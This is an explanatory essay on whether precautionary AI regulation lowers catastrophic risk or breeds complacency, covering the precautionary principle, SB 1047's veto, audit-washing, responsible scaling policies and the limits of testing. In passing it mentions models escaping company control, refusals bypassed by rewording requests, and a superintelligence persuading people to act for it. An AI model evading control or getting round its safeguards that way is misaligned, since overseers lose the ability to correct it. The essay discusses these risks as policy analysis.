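# Does precautionary regulation reduce catastrophic AI risk or create complacency about it?

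## What is precautionary regulation of AI, and how could it breed complacency?

Precautionary regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means taking measures against severe harm from AI systems before anyone can say how likely that harm is. The usual measures are safety tests, published safety plans, duties to report accidents, and outside audits. Some are required by law, and others are voluntary commitments by AI companies. Supporters hold that such measures lower the risk and make stricter ones easier to introduce later. Critics fear that they breed complacency, meaning that people are less vigilant, or do less to reduce a risk, than the remaining danger warrants. People who believe that somebody has dealt with a danger may stop working on it, so a weak measure could leave them worse off than no measure.

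Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes mass death, or damage on a similar scale, through misuse or loss of human control. Misuse means that a person intends the harm and the system helps, for instance with a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way of regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, says that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Drawing on work published before December 2025, the report concludes that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but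 were improving in relevant ones, such as operating autonomously. Both risks mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Evidence about what future models might do comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory, and there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate a probability.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers faced the same difficulty decades ago with pollutants whose effects science had not settled. Their answer was the precautionary principle, whose standard wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not treat a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures". This weak version of the principle commits a government to rather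 little, since the government can still choose which measure to take. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), otherwise a severe critic of the principle, does not object to the weak version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He calls it a truism, worth stating because some people and industries demand certainty before they will spend anything. In a poll he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans wanted no costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be serious.

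The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the proponent of a risky activity rather than on the public. Environmentalists meeting in 1998 issued the Wingspread Declaration, which takes this approach and also drops the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible. Sunstein notes that much then depends on what exactly the proponent has to show.

Another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, ranked the versions by strictness. Under the weakest, regulators may act despite uncertainty. Under the second, they add a margin of safety below the level at which harm has appeared. The third requires anyone who engages in the activity to use the best available technology unless they can show that the activity poses no appreciable risk, and the strictest bans the activity unless they can show this. Sunstein adds a version in which people who expose others to an uncertain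 risk must disclose what they know about it. A duty to publish an AI safety plan would fit Sunstein's version, while a ban on more capable models until their makers prove them safe would fit Stewart's strictest. Critics who call "precaution" too strict and critics who call AI rules too weak may therefore be thinking of opposite ends of the scale.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of what international law requires of states, argues for putting the burden of proof on AI developers. Its reasoning comes from Judge Weeramantry, who argued in a dissent in the 1995 *Nuclear Tests* proceedings at the International Court of Justice that the party that creates a danger may hold most of the information about it. On this argument, developers should fully understand the threat from a product before they put it on the market.

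Bengio and colleagues write that the inner workings of models are poorly understood, and that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards (they call this the "evaluation gap"). Developers still know more than regulators do, which is a good reason to make them produce the evidence. But it may be that no developer can prove safety, in which case the strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires that proof, amounts to an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also gives a milder reading, in which the principle justifies restrictive rules without requiring them and helps to shield states from claims under international economic law.

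### Precautions have risks of their own

Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. A government that requires long trials before approving a medicine protects patients from bad drugs but also delays their access to good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident is likely to burn more coal. If every option carries some risk, a principle that forbids risky steps forbids both regulating and doing nothing. Sunstein argues that people miss this because they weigh a loss from a new technology more heavily than an equal gain forgone, and because they neglect a regulation's effects elsewhere in the system.

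The charge of complacency is a special case of this objection, since one effect a precaution can have elsewhere in the system is to make people relax. But people who make this charge against AI safeguards often want more regulation, while Sunstein was warning about too much. The objection doesn't show that the effect is large, but it does mean that anyone defending a safeguard has to account for more than its direct benefit.

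The standard reply, which Sunstein himself has developed, is that catastrophic and irreversible harms deserve separate treatment. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option", paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. An inspectorate with trained staff and legal access to AI laboratories might be such an option, worth having even if today's models turned out to be harmless. A companion article, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), gives three grounds for guarding against worst cases in particular: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, politicians put off measures whose costs fall now and whose benefits lie in the distant future, and sometimes nobody can put a probability on the loss.

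### Choosing by the worst outcome

When probabilities are unknown, some theorists recommend the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated it in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) with a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B. But if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million, A might well be the better choice, so the rule is meant for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

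*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) explains that Gardiner took his conditions for using the rule from John Rawls. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face outcomes under the other options that he could hardly accept. Gardiner added that the threat must be credible, not merely imaginable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about the leading environmental cases, and proposes a handful of separate precautionary practices instead.

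In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Matthew Tokson (2024) argues that AI is a prime candidate for precautionary regulation. He was responding to the newsletter AI Snake Oil, whose writers held that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that history offers no guide to the chance of extinction through AI. Tokson cites a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He adds that each step towards such an outcome has precedents: machines that already outperform people in narrow fields, systems that pursued a goal their makers never intended, and species that died out after a more capable one arrived. One can estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. But each estimate rests on a loose analogy, so the method supports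 the claim that the risk is not negligible far better than it supports any particular figure.

Sunstein has doubts about the condition that the chooser cares little about the gains, because eliminating the worst cases of AI would sacrifice a great deal of money, health and safety, which people do care about. In the earlier article *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but allowed that it may make sense when nobody can assign probabilities. He proposes a rough balancing that needs no probabilities, weighing how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes against what one loses by ruling it out. If a new technology offers $2 billion a year at best and a loss of $10 million at worst, maximin would have regulators ban it, which looks foolish if a $10 million loss is no great matter. The answer changes when the worst case is extinction.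 The 2024 essay ends by calling strong protective measures reasonable against unknown probabilities of genuine catastrophe, including from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, which puts Sunstein closer to Tokson than their tone suggests.

Maximin is less helpful for judging partial safeguards. A test that catches half of all dangerous models makes the worst outcome less likely but no less bad. Strictly applied, the rule therefore gives no reason to prefer a partial safeguard to none, and supports only measures that remove the worst outcome altogether. Tokson praises a 2024 California bill, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models, as a small step in the right direction. That may be true, but maximin cannot justify the bill, and anyone who defends such a measure has to argue about likelihoods, at least relative ones.

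### Too early or too late

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society stays exposed to harms that could be severe.

There is a reasonable argument for waiting to regulate, since time can turn an unknown probability into a known one. But delay also has drawbacks, and Sunstein observes that the same lack of information that favors waiting prevents an agency from calculating how large they will be. Some early measures ease this dilemma by producing evidence. A duty to report accidents, for example, gives a regulator information it would otherwise get late or never. Early measures can still breed complacency if they become entrenched, because a measure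 that does little and stays in force for ten years can take the place of one that would have done more.

The measures at issue, which go by the name of safeguards whether law requires them or companies adopt them voluntarily, are mostly these:

- An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, often carried out before release.
- A compute threshold is a legal trigger, so that certain duties begin once a developer has used more than a set amount of calculation to train a model.
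- A safety framework is a company's published plan, which states the capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them.
- A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
- Incident reporting means that a developer informs an authority or the public when a system has caused harm or come close to it.
- In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer has done what it claims or what the law requires.
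- Technical safeguards act on the system itself, for example by making a model refuse dangerous requests or by watching for misuse.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices legal requirements. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but they find that layered safeguards are more robust than any single one, and they expect some harmful incidents to occur anyway. A company can withdraw a voluntary plan whenever it becomes inconvenient, but a law stays in force until legislators change it, so an argument against safeguards that rests on how easily companies drop their promises needs more support before it applies to statutes.

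### Three routes to complacency

A safeguard could make developers, officials, or the public and its legislators complacent. The mechanism differs by group, as does the evidence that would reveal it.

Safety tests may lead developers to take more risk. After its model passes a set of evaluations, a company might release the model sooner, or give it more freedom to act on its own, than it would have dared to without the tests. This is called risk compensation, and researchers have looked for it in fields such as road safety. Taking a little more risk is reasonable if the tests really have shown the model to be safer. It becomes complacent only when the added risk outweighs the safety gained from the tests.

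Officials may mistake complete paperwork for evidence that a model is safe. For example, a regulator might receive a safety framework and a test report, check that every required heading is there, and close the file. This review does not make the model safer, but the regulator now believes that it is. This is false reassurance, a belief, caused by the presence of a safeguard, that a system is safer than the evidence shows. It can occur even when everyone acts in good faith, because officials can count documents but have no comparable way to observe how a model will behave in use.

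Legislators and the public may stop asking for stricter regulation. Once a parliament has passed an AI law, or the leading companies have signed a pledge, legislators can tell voters that the problem is being dealt with, and a stricter bill seems less urgent. Social scientists call this crowding out. The opposite effect, crowding in, is also possible. A first law can create an agency that finds problems and lead to reports that journalists read. Companies that have already paid to comply may also resist the next step less. Experiments on other policies have looked for both effects.

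### When does a modest rule pay?

Whether a modest safeguard does more good than harm depends on how large these effects are compared with the direct benefit. A short calculation shows what one would have to know. Let a modest rule cut the risk directly by a share *d*, and let changes in behaviour push the risk back up by a share *b*. A stronger measure, perhaps a halt, would cut the risk by a share *D*. The probability that governments adopt the stronger measure is *q* if there is no modest rule and *r* if there is one. The expected risk is then the starting risk multiplied by

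(1 − *d*)(1 + *b*)(1 − *rD*) with the modest rule, and by

(1 − *qD*) without it.

The modest rule is worthwhile when the first figure is smaller than the second. The starting risk appears on both sides and cancels out, so people who think the chance of catastrophe is 1% and people who think it is 20% can use the same comparison. This is useful because nobody can establish the starting risk.

The numbers in this example are invented, and only illustrate the calculation. Suppose *d* = 10%, *b* = 0, *D* = 80% and *q* = 30%. Without the rule, the risk falls to 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76 of its starting value. With the rule, it falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.8*r*), which equals 0.76 when *r* is about 19%. So the rule could lower the chance of the stronger measure from 30% to 20% and still be narrowly worth having.

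If developers respond by taking more risk, so that *b* = 10%, the direct benefit almost disappears, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. *r* must then stay above about 29%, and almost any crowding out makes the rule a mistake.

If the rule also makes the stronger measure more likely, it reduces risk in two ways. With *b* back at zero and *r* raised from 30% to 40%, the risk falls to 0.9 × 0.68, or about 0.61 of its starting value. It would be 0.68 if *r* had stayed at 30%, and 0.76 with no rule. About half of the improvement comes from the rule itself and half from the higher chance of the stronger measure. If *r* instead falls to 10%, the risk is 0.83 of its starting value, which is higher than with no rule.

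| Direct cut *d* | Behavioural offset *b* | Chance of stronger measure without the rule *q* | The rule pays if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 30% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 29% |
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| 25% | 0 | 30% | any value |
| 10% | 0 | 10% | any value |

*Invented numbers, with* D *= 80% throughout.*

If behaviour does not change, a rule whose direct cut *d* is larger than *qD* reduces risk on balance, even if it eliminates any chance of the stronger measure. The crowding-out argument therefore matters only if one thinks the stronger measure is both effective and reasonably likely. A critic who wants a halt but gives it a 5% chance would lose little by accepting a modest rule, unless the rule makes developers bolder. In the table's third row, the behavioural offset outweighs the direct cut, so the rule can be justified only if it improves the odds of a stronger measure.

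Risk-taking by developers is *b*, which would be negative if a rule made them more careful. The difference between *q* and *r* represents crowding out or crowding in. The officials' error mostly means that the true *d* is smaller than the one on paper, but an official who tells a minister that all is well also lowers *r*.

The calculation assumes that the effects multiply, meaning the stronger measure removes the same share of the remaining risk with or without the modest rule. This cannot be quite right, since a halt would make many tests redundant, but with these numbers the assumption makes little difference. If the modest rule added nothing once the stronger measure was in force, the first break-even point would move from 19% to 20% and the second would stay at about 29%. Timing matters more, because a strong measure that comes after the catastrophe is worthless. *q* and *r* should therefore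 be read as the chance that it comes in time. Later sections cover the available evidence on each term.

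## Who argues that AI safeguards give false reassurance, and on what grounds?

Politicians, academics, campaigners for a halt and free-market analysts have all warned that AI safeguards give false reassurance, but they mean different things by it. Some think that a law covers the wrong systems, or that paperwork has replaced control. Others think that a weak measure is preventing a stronger one, or that precaution is the wrong approach. People often conflate these four arguments, although evidence for one may not support another. In the calculation above, the complaints about coverage and paperwork concern the direct cut, and the complaint about weak measures concerns crowding out. The case against precaution is mostly about benefits forgone, which the calculation leaves out.

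### The rule covers the wrong models

On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic harm from AI. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, as Wiener's office explained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm and put guardrails in place. According to KQED's *California Blinks*, they would also have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

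In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He still agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he called for safety protocols with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

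This argument justifies a veto only if a model's danger is not closely tied to its training cost, the public mistakes a law on large models for a solution to the whole problem, and the harm from that mistake outweighs the law's benefits.

The claim about training cost has some support. One commentator, Ashwinee Panda, thought Newsom's point prescient, since developers can transfer a large model's abilities to a small one by training the small model on the large one's outputs, a method called distillation. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 but supports its successor, SB 53, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that thresholds based on training compute will age poorly, and proposed rules that apply to companies instead. Newsom offered no evidence for his claim about the public. A poll at the time found 62% in favour of the bill and 25% against, but those figures don't show how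 safe the law would have made people feel.

Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He said the veto left companies under no binding restrictions from US policymakers and that their voluntary commitments were unenforceable. He also told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was going through the legislature, which is odd if the governor wanted the bill to cover more.

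The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's stated reason for the veto. He argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that covered more models. Weeks earlier, Newsom had warned of a "chilling effect", which Mowshowitz took to be a worry about small developers, whom the bill exempted. Mowshowitz attributed the veto to worries about innovation, industry lobbying or presidential ambition, and found only one person, Ball, who believed even some of the governor's explanation.

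Mowshowitz may well be right about the motive, but an argument can be sound even if the person making it is insincere. A better objection is that the veto did nothing about small models either. SB 1047 mainly required developers of large models to write, publish and follow a safety plan, which would not have stopped California from covering smaller models later. Newsom's argument therefore works only if the law would have made that later step less likely, and this needs its own evidence.

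Researchers can partly answer how much of the catastrophic risk comes from models below the threshold. If small models become dangerous only by copying large ones, tests on the large ones at least give early warning of what the small ones will soon be able to do. But if a modest model trained on biological data can become dangerous without copying a large one, a threshold based on training cost will miss it, and Newsom was right about the coverage, whatever his reasons.

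The bill's limited enforcement may have been a more serious weakness. Before the bill reached the governor, Wiener removed a provision letting the attorney general sue companies over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred, and dropped plans for a state division for oversight and enforcement. The scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry who was unhappy about the veto, told KQED that the watered-down bill had mainly symbolic value. A law that requires a plan but gives officials little power to question it could mislead the public even if it covered every model.

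### Compliance replaces control

Paz (2025) makes the most general version of this argument in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a white paper from the National University of Tucumán in Argentina. He criticizes risk-based regulation, which sorts AI systems into classes such as "low" and "high" risk and gives each class its own duties, as the European Union's AI Act does. This approach depends on regulators being able to list the harms in advance, and on the causes of harm staying the same once the rules are in force. Paz thinks neither condition holds, because companies adapt by redesigning products to fall into a lower class, passing risks on to their customers, or moving into activities that nobody is watching. He argues that the accumulating documents, audits and certificates "create a false sense of control".

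Paz illustrates this with a law against discrimination by automated systems in hiring and lending, which requires bias audits, explanations and human oversight for any high-risk system. Companies respond by splitting one decision among several components, perhaps a filter, a ranking tool and a human reviewer who sees only what the filter lets through. Each component falls below the legal threshold. Auditors check the components one at a time and find nothing wrong, because the discrimination comes from how the components work together. The harm continues in a form that is harder to detect.

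The scenario is invented. Paz says it reflects a pattern seen repeatedly, but he gives no data on how often it occurs or how much harm moves elsewhere. It is also about discrimination, and it isn't obvious how far it applies to catastrophic risk. A company can divide a hiring decision into steps more easily than it can divide the training of a frontier model. But several companies could share responsibility for what an AI agent does, with each meeting its own obligations and none overseeing the agent as a whole.

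Paz rejects the obvious remedy of improving the risk categories and measurements because, he argues, risk is not a fixed property of a system. He would rather treat each rule as provisional, simulate how companies might respond to it, and judge it by what happens across the whole system. By his own reasoning, though, companies would adapt to those measures too. His argument supports revising the rules frequently rather than having none, and he says himself that regulating AI is not futile.

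Writers on audits describe a more concrete version of the problem, which they call audit-washing. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) defines it as powerful interests using an audit to create the impression of accountability without supporting the real thing. In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022), Goodman and Tréhu examined audits of automated decision systems for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. Computer Weekly reported their conclusion that poor audits are at best meaningless and at worst deflect attention from harms or even excuse them.

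Audits can give false reassurance even when the law requires them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of AI hiring tools, and researchers have found that an audit can comply with the law and still assess bias incompletely. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) reviews this work before turning to software that interprets DNA evidence. It adds that a loosely worded audit standard can lend credibility to a bad audit, because an auditor can meet the standard without producing the kind of audit it was meant to require.

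In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) call current approaches to AI auditing insufficient and potentially "actively harmful". They think a company's audits of itself easily become safety-washing, and that standards written by the industry lack credibility. They prefer external audits, provided that someone credible sets the standards.

Critics of audits mostly want to improve them. Goodman and Tréhu found that auditing could be a robust way to hold AI systems accountable, but that present arrangements are not yet adequate. A 2024 review by Birhane and colleagues, summarised in *Can AI be Accountable?*, found that audits outside academia had often led to significant sanctions and changes, such as the UK data regulator's fine on TikTok over its use of children's data.

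*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the most detailed reply, drawing lessons from other industries, including finance. The collapses of Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors had missed or overlooked fraud, showed that auditors must be independent and disclose conflicts of interest. Auditors also need to combine standard checklists with professional judgement about the whole system, or companies will learn to game the checklists. Because audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, an audit scheme should either openly exclude some kinds of deception or require unusually deep access, demanding tests and severe penalties for misrepresentation. The first option would do a lot to prevent false reassurance, since the public would know what the auditor had not looked for.

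The way to judge an audit scheme is to count how often auditors find a serious fault that the developer had missed or hidden, and how often the developer then changes or delays a release. A regulator could also plant known faults and see who finds them. If auditors rarely catch anything that matters, the critics are right about the scheme, although it would take further evidence to show that anybody had relaxed because of it. (Whether any test can establish that a frontier model is safe is a harder question, and the next section deals with it.)

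### A weak measure takes the place of a strong one

People who want much stricter control of AI have a different complaint, which they first made about voluntary promises. One such promise is a responsible scaling policy (RSP), an early form of safety framework that sets conditions under which a company would stop deploying or building more capable models until its protections improved. In October 2023, Anthropic was the only AI company that had published one.

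In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos (writing as simeon_c, 2023) compared these policies with risk management in other dangerous industries. He had spent some months studying nuclear safety, where American regulators require reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage to one in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy gave no such figure. It described a model at a certain level of capability as "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own outside the company's control, and Campos asked whether that meant one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand. Without a figure, nobody can tell afterwards whether the company managed the risk badly or was unlucky.

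He also objected to what he called the white knight clause, which lets a company carry on with a dangerous system if it believes that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead. Every company regards itself as one of the good ones, so the clause cancels the commitment. Anthropic had included only a weakened version, but the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that promoted RSPs, offered the clause as an option.

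Besides these faults in the policies themselves, there is the complaint that an RSP creates complacency by giving the impression that somebody has covered the risks. Campos expected companies to lobby for a weak version. He thought policymakers would accept it because they could not tell it from a strong one and because it seemed to spare them a choice between safety and progress. Defenders promised to raise the standard over time, but he asked for an example of any industry that had done so within five years, and noted that aviation took decades, with crashes along the way. If dangerous systems were only a few years off, there would be no time to replace a bad framework. He wanted companies to call their policies "voluntary safety commitments" and to say outright that governments should not adopt them as law.

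Campos wanted to replace them with ordinary risk management, required by law, with numerical limits on acceptable risk. This would amount to a demand for a halt only if no company could show that it met the limits.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, had already made the opposite case in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). In his plan, companies first promise to stop at certain levels of capability until they meet safety targets. Governments see the system working and turn it into binding law. By the time models might be capable of taking over from humans, researchers can inspect a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden dangers, and the law requires this inspection. Companies that cannot pass are blocked, which amounts to a pause with a clear condition for ending it. Hubinger thought this would be easier to win than an immediate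 stop, because companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones. He also argued that political influence grows with use, so an early success makes the next one more likely.

Hubinger replied to Campos that he found the criticism frustrating because he too thought existing RSPs insufficient. He thought they really disagreed about whether enacting RSPs would make better regulation easier to pass later, and whether opportunities to legislate would come "in rapid succession" as AI grew in economic importance. Hubinger believed both, while Campos doubted that there would be time. Paul Christiano, another supporter, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's made a pause more likely, but that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

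Some readers of Hubinger's post worried less about the policies themselves than about how governments would understand them. One commenter feared that governments would mistake inadequate RSPs for adequate ones, and thought this would be much worse than having policies that were obviously inadequate. Hubinger said he shared this worry. Another commenter quoted an October 2023 interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's policy and said that the "extreme position" of simply stopping did not make much sense to him. The interview shows a company presenting its framework as the reasonable alternative to a pause, but it is not evidence that a pause would otherwise have happened.

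Hubinger's plan has only partly held up. The voluntary stage seems to have gone better than Campos might have expected, since Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies with safety frameworks in 2025, but the later stages look worse. At the start of 2025, a commenter who had found the post mostly reasonable wrote that he no longer saw a likely path to good RSPs at 80% of companies, or to lasting regulation that would enforce them, if powerful AI came soon. Another commenter wrote that the post had not clearly distinguished voluntary commitments from laws, and that the world had mostly got voluntary commitments, with the possible exception of the European Union's code of practice. By then Anthropic had also loosened its stated willingness to pause alone.

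Some people who want a halt still see value in weaker measures. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants a strong international agreement that bans superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He recognises that this would need a great deal of political support, and asks how much modest rules would reduce the risk of extinction in the meantime. He thinks they would be useful mainly as preparation for stronger rules, because they could build the means to monitor AI and make politicians more comfortable regulating it. But he finds the evidence mixed on whether weak rules lead to strong ones.

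The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, sets out four possible courses for governments in its *Summary* (2026). Under "Light-Touch", governments mostly let AI companies act as they see fit. Under "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, which they could later use to impose a moratorium. A modest law that creates inspectors and a register of large computing facilities would be a step towards "Off Switch and Halt", but a law that requires only a published plan would contribute much less.

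In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Miles Brundage argues that governments lost valuable time in 2025 and that the best anyone can now hope for is to remove about 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that slower AI progress would have allowed. He therefore considers it unrealistic to wait for a complete framework, whereas Campos, who also thinks time is short, concludes that a bad framework would be impossible to correct.

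To settle this dispute, we would need to know whether legislators who have a weak measure in place are more or less likely to pass a strong one before it is too late. We can't learn this from RSPs, because nobody knows what governments would have done in 2023 without them. Hubinger thought at the time that a full stop was unrealistic, and if he was right, RSPs cannot have displaced much.

### Precaution is the wrong tool

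*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that risk management derived from the precautionary principle does not suit large language models such as ChatGPT. According to the paper, regulators developed their methods for older "big data" AI, which works on different principles. A regulator can list in advance what might go wrong with a program that only scores loan applications, but no list will cover every use of a language model, which can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus. The paper concludes that rules for specific applications are likely to work better than general ones.

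The paper compares AI regulation with the regulation of medicines. American regulators require extensive tests before a drug goes on sale and continued monitoring afterwards, and the manufacturer must prove that it is safe. The European Union has applied a similar approach to AI, requiring testing and approval for high-risk applications and lighter disclosure for others. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes the AEI fellow Bronwyn Howell, who argues that this approach fails because rules based on risk management cannot prevent harm from outcomes that nobody can know in advance. She accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns.

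AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) argues that AI safeguards can give false reassurance, and compares them to the nineteenth-century laws that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car. Regulators were thinking of runaway horses, the danger they knew. The flag kept cars to walking pace and, according to the post, gave the public a false sense of security, because people who relied on it did not learn how to behave around fast traffic. However, the post offers no evidence that pedestrians were more careless once the flags had gone.

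*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, also oppose precaution, because nobody has the data to estimate the risk. For Gardiner and Sunstein, that ignorance is a reason for precaution when the worst outcome is catastrophic. Howell's willingness to let society learn from some harm makes sense for harms like car accidents, which are terrible for the victims but leave everyone else able to change the rules. A catastrophe would leave much less room for learning, so the AEI argument, which is strongest on ordinary harms, is weakest on the ones that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

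Rules for specific uses also have a practical problem, because terrorists will not follow them as a hospital or a bank would. Mowshowitz, replying to Newsom's similar preference for regulating by use, argued that a sufficiently capable general model can be put to any purpose once people have access to it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can withdraw it. Only the developer can prevent the harm, and only before release. Mowshowitz also doubted that people who want light regulation would like use-based rules. Ball, who shares their concern for innovation, pointed to a California rule that requires anyone seeking a state contract to document all their uses of generative AI, and feared that many similar rules would follow.

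Ball's own argument for waiting is that early rules are hard to undo and could bring about the outcomes they were supposed to prevent, so governments should, with some exceptions, let a problem take shape first. This argument does not depend on the difference between old and new AI. It is a reasonable worry about badly designed rules, but a less persuasive reason to put off measures that mainly collect information.

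The choice between AEI and Mowshowitz depends on where the worst harms are likely to start. Sector regulators can write rules for identifiable uses, such as software that runs a power grid, but those rules will not reach harms from criminals with a general-purpose model or from a model that acts outside anyone's control.

### Four remedies for one bill

The four arguments imply incompatible changes to SB 1047. Newsom's argument supports a broader rule that also covers dangerous small models. The critics of audits could have kept the bill's scope but asked for better checks, with independent auditors, real access to the models and the enforcement powers that Wiener had removed. Advocates of a halt would have wanted a point at which training must stop, and an international agreement as well, because a single state cannot stop development elsewhere. AEI's reasoning suggests dropping the bill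 and writing rules case by case for particular applications.

An amendment that satisfied one of these critics would often have displeased another. Extending the bill to small models would have subjected more developers to the kind of general rule AEI opposes. Extra audits would have added to the paperwork Paz distrusts. Case-by-case rules would have left companies free to train ever more capable models, which campaigners for a halt most want to prevent. An opponent who uses all four arguments against the bill still has to choose which remedy should replace it.

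## Can tests and thresholds give assurance about systems whose behaviour cannot be predicted?

Most AI safeguards depend on tests. An evaluation that finds a dangerous capability triggers a safety framework, auditors check the developer's results, and safety cases cite those results as evidence. But tests cover a limited number of situations, and users will put the model in many others. If an advanced system can act differently in those situations, passing the tests does not mean it is safe, and a rule that lets companies release any model that passes would reassure people without protecting them. Some critics conclude that only a halt would be enough.

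Tests sample only some of a system's possible behaviour. How much this limits the assurance they can give depends on what is unpredictable and whether a regulator needs to predict it.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

Nobody can predict exactly which capabilities a training run will produce. Bengio and colleagues attribute this partly to training objectives that capture only some of what a developer wants. A company may want an accurate and helpful assistant but train the model to predict the next word in a text. The developer can test the finished model to find out what it can do, provided the tests cover the right capabilities and nothing went wrong during training.

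It is also hard to predict what a trained model will do in a new situation. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have got past those refusals by rewording the requests in simple ways. Testers cannot try every possible wording.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are harder to predict because they can affect one another. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the researchers Rahwan and Cebrian as writing that some behaviours of complex AI agents appear only through interaction with the world and with other agents. For example, two trading programs that are each sensible alone might drive a price down by reacting to each other's sales. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups, so testers cannot check every combination. The evaluations discussed below mostly examine one model at a time and reveal little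 about these interactions.

### Can anyone predict a smarter system?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a short proof that nobody can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could do so could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which the definition rules out. Yampolskiy points to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose developers did not know its next move and could predict only that it would try to win. He concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible, though he still thinks safer AI is worth pursuing.

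The proof concerns exact and complete prediction, which safety may not require. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's reply that people who cannot predict a smarter agent's exact actions may still be able to inspect its design and predict the consequences of running it. For example, someone who loses every game to a chess computer can be certain that it will never castle twice in a game, because the program allows only legal moves. Safety engineers want limits like this, which hold whichever actions the system selects.

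Such limits are easiest to set where people know all the rules, as in chess. A model on a computer with no network connection cannot send an e-mail, but it might persuade somebody to send one. Yampolskiy gives human psychology as one example of a field with so many unknowns that a smarter system could find strategies nobody would recognise in advance.

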